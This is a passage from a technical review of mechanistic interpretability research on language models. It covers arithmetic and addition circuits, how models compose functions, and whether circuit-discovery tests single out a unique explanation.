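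The six heads also matter in tasks that involve no addition. Gemma relied on them when the examples shifted every multiple-choice answer forward by one letter, and when the examples replaced each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet. It kept some of its accuracy on both tasks without the six heads, so it must also use other heads.

Addition in base 8 shows the limits of this arrangement. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so 25+16 is 43 instead of 41, and 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. A model could add in base 10 and then add 2 whenever the last digits sum to 8 or more. Gemma seems to attempt this with an adder and a way to adjust the result, but it mostly hasn't learned when to make the adjustment. When no adjustment was needed, it correctly left 93 of 100 sums unchanged. When the last digits summed to 8 or 9, it answered only 16 of 100 correctly, and when they summed to 10 or more,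 only 14. With the six heads replaced, it never adjusted a sum.

Path patching gave similar groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, though the last group was less distinct in Mistral. The account of Gemma is still incomplete. Ye and colleagues searched for the circuit using prompts with four examples, on which Gemma was right only 33% of the time. The circuit they found does not fully reproduce the model's behaviour, and they did not examine what the MLPs contribute.

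### Through the intermediate step, or straight to the answer

A model can produce the result of two steps without performing them one after the other. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied this in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* using 18 tasks that each combine two functions. One task maps a book to its author and then to the author's birth year, for example *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* to John Boyne to 1971. Another adds 100 to a number and doubles the result. The prompt contained ten examples of inputs and final answers but omitted the intermediate step.

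One test of whether a model passed through the intermediate step applies the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and records how highly the intermediate word ranks. In 82% of the examples that Llama 3 3B got right, the intermediate word either reached first or second place at some layer or never entered the top ten. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the opposite nearly always appeared first in English. The director's name almost never appeared in the task of going from a film to its director's year of birth.

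Adding 10 and doubling left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling, even though the tasks are similar. On the second task, some examples showed a clear intermediate number and others did not. So a model that has an adder will not necessarily use it as a separate step whenever a task could be solved that way.

The arrangement of the model's vectors for inputs and answers best predicted which route it took. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, when added to the embedding of any input, would come close to the answer's unembedding vector. The better such a vector fitted, the weaker the trace of the intermediate step. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, and for about as much in the other models they tested. Perhaps the intermediate step is unnecessary when a model can get from input to answer by adding a fixed vector.

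There are reasons to be cautious about that explanation. The 65% figure comes from only 12 of the 18 tasks, because the model solved too few examples in the other six. The researchers fitted the vector only to the first token of each answer, and a fixed vector will fit well whenever those tokens are similar, as the first digits of directors' birth years may be. An intermediate step could also be present in a form that the unembedding does not reveal, although a second method of reading the stream gave similar results.

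The route accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. Both routes can give correct answers, so a new composite ability is not by itself evidence that a model has connected two older abilities. The model may instead have learned the combination as a single function.

Models can also have both parts but fail to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed at a combined task on examples where they could perform each step separately. Across four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can write out its reasoning before answering, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answers directly. These failures would not occur if success depended only on having every skill, as in the simplest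 version of the multiplying model, so connecting the parts seems to be a further requirement.

### Putting a trained adder into a new network

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tested whether an adder can serve a new purpose by building one into a larger network. They first trained small adders that could handle the long carries that Quirke and Barez's one-layer network had failed on. They then copied the weights of a two-layer adder with three heads per layer into part of the larger network, which usually had three layers and four heads per layer. The remaining weights started out random. They trained the whole network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

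Most of these networks soon added and subtracted accurately, and they used the inserted parts for both. In one network, addition used 42 of the 48 inserted units, where a unit is a head or MLP at a particular token position. Subtraction used 40 when the answer was positive and 29 when it was negative.

Many units had gained new functions. A unit that had added the two digits in a column now also subtracted the second from the first and the first from the second. For the digits 7 and 3, it would give 0 (the last digit of 10), 4, and 6 (the last digit of 3 − 7 after borrowing ten). Units that had detected carries now also detected borrows. Later parts of the network selected the right result based on the operation and the sign of the answer.

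When Quirke and colleagues replaced the entire internal state that determines the operation, a subtraction produced the correct digit for addition in 96% of cases, but changing any single direction in that state never did. In a six-digit network, three heads together deliver the borrow. Replacing all three changed the answer every time, while replacing only one did almost nothing, so testing one head at a time would have missed the connection. In an eight-digit network, a single head was mostly responsible for delivering the borrow.

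Reuse of the inserted adder is evidence that networks build new abilities from old parts, but two comparisons with networks that learned both operations from random weights weaken it. First, those networks shared units between addition and subtraction in the same way, so a network doesn't need a finished adder to arrive at this arrangement. Second, the results give no sign that inserting an adder generally improves accuracy. With six digits and the same seed, a network with an inserted adder made no mistakes in a million additions or a million subtractions, and one without made a single mistake. With 11 digits, the network with the inserted adder made 11,066 mistakes in a million additions, while the one without made none. These are single runs, so they don't show that insertion is harmful.

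The second comparison tests whether the adder has to change. In some runs the researchers restored its original weights every 100 steps. They report that this slowed learning and lowered accuracy, and conclude that the adder must be free to adapt. With six digits, a network whose attention heads they kept restoring got 8 subtractions in a million wrong. One whose heads and MLPs they kept restoring got 3,120 wrong, but was still 99.7% accurate. An almost unchanged adder can therefore be part of a network that subtracts, although these two networks had an extra layer that could have done more of the computation.

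Large models use some of the same parts for addition and subtraction. In Gemma 4 12B, Juan and colleagues found the directions that control the answer to additions and used them to change the answers to subtractions, and vice versa. On average, this had 77% of the effect of using directions found for the same operation. The figure was 53% between written sums and pictures of the same sums, but it rose to 91% when the researchers first rotated and rescaled the values. The model arranges the numbers in much the same way for text and pictures but places them along different directions, so a part that takes its input from one can't fully use the other without a conversion. Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty when they moved weights between networks with different seeds. The measurements come from layer 43 of 48, where the answer is nearly ready, so they can't show whether text and pictures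 go through the same adder.

### When the connections form

These studies show that one adder can serve several tasks and that separate heads can modify its result, sometimes for a task that was probably rare or absent in training. In the off-by-one task, the new function appears within a single prompt, without any change to the weights. But in all of these studies, researchers examined the networks only after training, so they did not see a connection form while a large model gained an ability.

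A finished model shows little about the order in which its parts developed. Llama may have learned to add first and later learned to send months to the adder, or text about dates may have helped build the adder. Either history could produce the same 28 neurons. Quirke and colleagues controlled the order, but in a small network trained specifically for arithmetic, and they looked for reuse only after training.

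Applying the patches between sums and months to a series of checkpoints could answer the question. Suppose an early checkpoint cannot say what month is six months after August. If patching that question into a sum already produces 14, but patching "6+8=" into a question about months does not produce "February", then the model can feed months into the adder but cannot convert the result back into a month. If the first patch also fails but the model can add ordinary numbers, it lacks the earlier step that converts months into numbers.

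## Whether the tests single out one explanation

The patches between sums and months are good evidence that Llama adds 6 and 8. However, passing a test supports an explanation less if rival explanations would also have passed. Researchers usually test only the explanation they propose, so they seldom learn how many others would have done as well. The dispute over permutation networks arose only because a second team repeated the first team's work.

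Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the accepted tests. They call an explanation identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that passes.

### Every explanation of a small network

Their first network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to check every circuit. An explanation of this network consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and a list of the neurons that carry out each gate. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that *a* or *b* is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, or *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.

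Researchers look for explanations in two ways. Some first look for a circuit that does the task by itself, then work out what each of its neurons computes. Others start with an algorithm, look for neurons that might hold its intermediate values, and test those neurons with interchange interventions.

Both searches found more than one explanation. Starting with the parts, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. Starting with the algorithm, they tried only two algorithms. Both fitted, and they found 159 placements in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

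A hypothetical network shows how so many readings can arise. Suppose one neuron outputs *a* + *b*, which is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A researcher can read this neuron as OR by counting any value above 0 as "on", or as AND by counting only 2. If the only other neuron is on just when both inputs are 1, the AND reading fails, because both neurons would then be off whether one input was 1 or neither was, and the output couldn't differ between those cases. But if several neurons output *a* + *b*, each can be read as OR or AND as long as at least one is OR. Two such neurons allow three readings, and ten allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023.

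The numbers of readings and placements rose steeply with network size when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates. Among networks with any valid explanation, those with two neurons per hidden layer had a median of 38 readings and 8 placements. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true numbers of readings are higher, because the researchers counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

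Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of competing explanations, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which should reduce the number, but they are also far larger, which should increase it. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

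One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, and that it may be enough for it to predict what the network will do and let people change the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. This defence holds as long as the explanations that pass the tests agree on whatever someone wants to predict. The explanations of the XOR network meet this condition because they all give the same output for each of its four possible inputs. But in a language model, column addition and rotation could agree on every sum a researcher has tried and differ on longer sums, where an explanation would be most useful.

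Another reply is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In the invented network, that rule would reject reading a neuron that outputs *a* + *b* as either OR or AND. The neuron counts how many inputs are 1, but OR ignores the difference between 1 and 2, and AND ignores the difference between 0 and 1.

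### When analysts choose different settings

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can check whether reasonable changes to the analysis lead to different ones. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. Two competent auditors should reach the same conclusion.

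Automatic circuit searches require many choices, such as how to score connections, what to replace removed activations with, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because in the others no circuit met the success threshold.

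Pairs of these combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a sparse one in the late layers. For the median pair of circuits, 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

Both figures partly reflect the sizes of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%, and about 18% of Mahale's pairs combined those two sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of equal size. The search therefore finds something about the model, but two auditors who had agreed on a size would still contradict each other more than a quarter of the time. Of the other choices,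 the measure of success had the most influence, but agreeing on it reduced the disagreement only from 73% to 59%.

More than half of the 7,561 combinations used the same measure of success, because most circuits failed the other three. Mahale studied one model and one task, and has planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia 160M.

### Different circuits for the same task

Disagreement about circuits would matter less if the circuits computed the same thing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for circuits that differ as much as possible by penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. On the indirect object task, it found two circuits in GPT-2 with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each always preferred the right name, even with the rest of the model set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. After 20 searches,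 only 11 connections were in every circuit. The paper concludes that a model has many mechanisms for one task and that all of them are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over when others fail.

The overlap makes these circuits look more different than they are, because it counts every connection equally. Eleven connections common to the circuits were enough on their own for over 90% accuracy. The researchers narrowed these down to three that still achieved 86.7%, and removing those three from the other circuits reduced accuracy to 52%, about what guessing between two names would give. The circuits seem to share a core, at least for the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues reply that when they handled the two possible orders of the names separately, they found working circuits for each order that avoided all three connections.

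The criterion for success also affects how many circuits qualify. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues required circuits to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, and the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When they required circuits only to pick the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 6%. The stricter test therefore reduced the variety but left much of it.

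In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether different circuits do different things. Five Pythia models continued a repeated sequence of words. The researchers searched for circuits separately with rare words, common words and words at frequency levels in between, and found 75 circuits. Circuits from different frequency levels overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same level. One might take this as a sign that the models process rare and common words differently.

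They then took the connections that the search had selected at only one frequency level and added them to the connections common to all levels. The added connections helped with other words 81–97% as much as with words of that frequency, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with the latter. Connections that the search had selected in at least three of its five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

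A test that could not detect real specialisation would give the same result, so they built a case where it exists. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six networks, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

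Mahale argues that phantom specialisation can't explain the contradictory statements about GPT-2. If those circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same examples right, but they agreed hardly more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy. This comparison may be unfair to Bayat Makou and colleagues, because circuits that can't do a task have no shared computation to find. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time, which is close to guessing if the score compares two names. But agreement stayed near chance even for the circuits with about 95% accuracy, so circuits that succeed equally often can still fail on different examples.

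### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Some demonstrations show that changing a small group of neurons changes an answer, without identifying the circuit. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires a model to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values from a question whose answer is Simba. The model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

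Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this kind of patch changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, and patching 12 random neurons never did. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin between the scores of the right answer and the intermediate one. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

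Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.7. Overcoming a margin of 3 takes five neurons, and a group of 12 contains two separate sets of five. Overcoming a margin of 5 takes eight, and any two sets of eight share at least four neurons. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Their effects in Yavuz's experiments were fairly close to additive, so two separate sets that each change an answer are weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

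An earlier experiment in the same study shows how a group of neurons can pass several tests and still be misleading. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the options by 27%, whereas zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects added up and carried over to reworded and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the margin barely changed. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, rather than information about a particular capital.

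Méloux and colleagues suggest relying on several kinds of test instead of a single criterion. Yavuz's result supports this, provided that the tests can fail for different reasons. Comparing the group of neurons with random neurons showed that the group matters, but only the test using values from other questions showed that it carried no detectable information about the answer.

### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

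In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose two further requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. They tested both requirements on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

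| Kind of part | Share of one example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 89% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 4% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are consistent because they contain many of the same MLPs whatever the task, and removing a whole MLP can damage almost anything the model does. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs.

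For neurons, low consistency may reflect how the model works rather than a faulty search. If Llama adds with a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues propose, different sums should rely on different neurons. Li and Subramani also point out that general-purpose parts could help a model apply old operations to new problems. In that case, a lack of specificity wouldn't be a defect and would be worth studying.

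The addition circuit was an exception among the circuits of heads and MLPs. When the researchers removed only the parts of it that were missing from another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is encouraging for attempts to locate an adder. It is also consistent with the finding that Llama uses its adder for calculations with months, because none of the other five tasks is about adding numbers.

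The search method is a more serious problem. The circuits that two methods found for the same task in the same model overlapped by 23% on average, while the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task. Someone comparing circuits from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

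Researchers can also assess a model by how much its circuit changes from one input to another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that a model that has learned a general method should use much the same circuit throughout a task. Sun scores each connection by how much removing it affects the answer, and treats two circuits as similar if they rank the connections in a similar order. This avoids having to decide which connections belong to the circuit.

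Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, using 64 problem types that differed in how many digits each number had. With a required rank correlation of 0.6, the types fell into about five families. One contained problems with a longer first number and another those with a longer second number. The model was generally more accurate when the first number was longer. Swapping the two numbers could change its accuracy by more than 20%, so it did not treat *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike.

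The number of families depends on the threshold, since at 0.4 all 64 types formed one family. Sun also did not test whether a circuit from one family works on problems from another, a check that Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend before concluding that two circuits differ in function. Gemma's accuracy depends on the order of the numbers, but a single method that is less reliable in one order could also produce this gap.

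### Redundancy in the network or weakness in the tests

There can be several acceptable circuits because the network has several mechanisms, or because the procedure doesn't distinguish a mechanism from its near copies. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three sources of variation, which require different checks.

| Source | How to check for it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The search is unstable | Repeat it with new examples of the same kind | Strong |
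| Several circuits meet the criterion | Look for others, then see whether a stricter criterion excludes them | Strong |
| The network has independent mechanisms | Remove one and see whether the network still works through another | Inconclusive |

Instability is the easiest problem to measure. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches at the same frequency level. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

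The way researchers test a circuit can hide how incomplete it is. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each selected head or MLP, including connections that the search rejected. In Pythia 1.4B, this lenient test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Such testing can therefore make a nearly useless set of connections look like a complete mechanism, or two such sets look like two mechanisms.

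Evidence of independent mechanisms has to come from tests on the whole network. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three core connections from an otherwise intact GPT-2, accuracy stayed at or above 99.8%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The model therefore has enough redundancy to compensate for losing one of these connections, but not two.

The two large circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 provide less support for independent mechanisms than their perfect scores suggest. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the missing 7% were essential to the second circuit, or it works only when the rest of the model is disabled. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could look for two circuits with no connections in common and remove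 each separately, then both together. The model has two independent mechanisms if it loses the ability only when both circuits are removed. If removing either one destroys the ability, the circuits are more likely to be overlapping descriptions of one larger computation.
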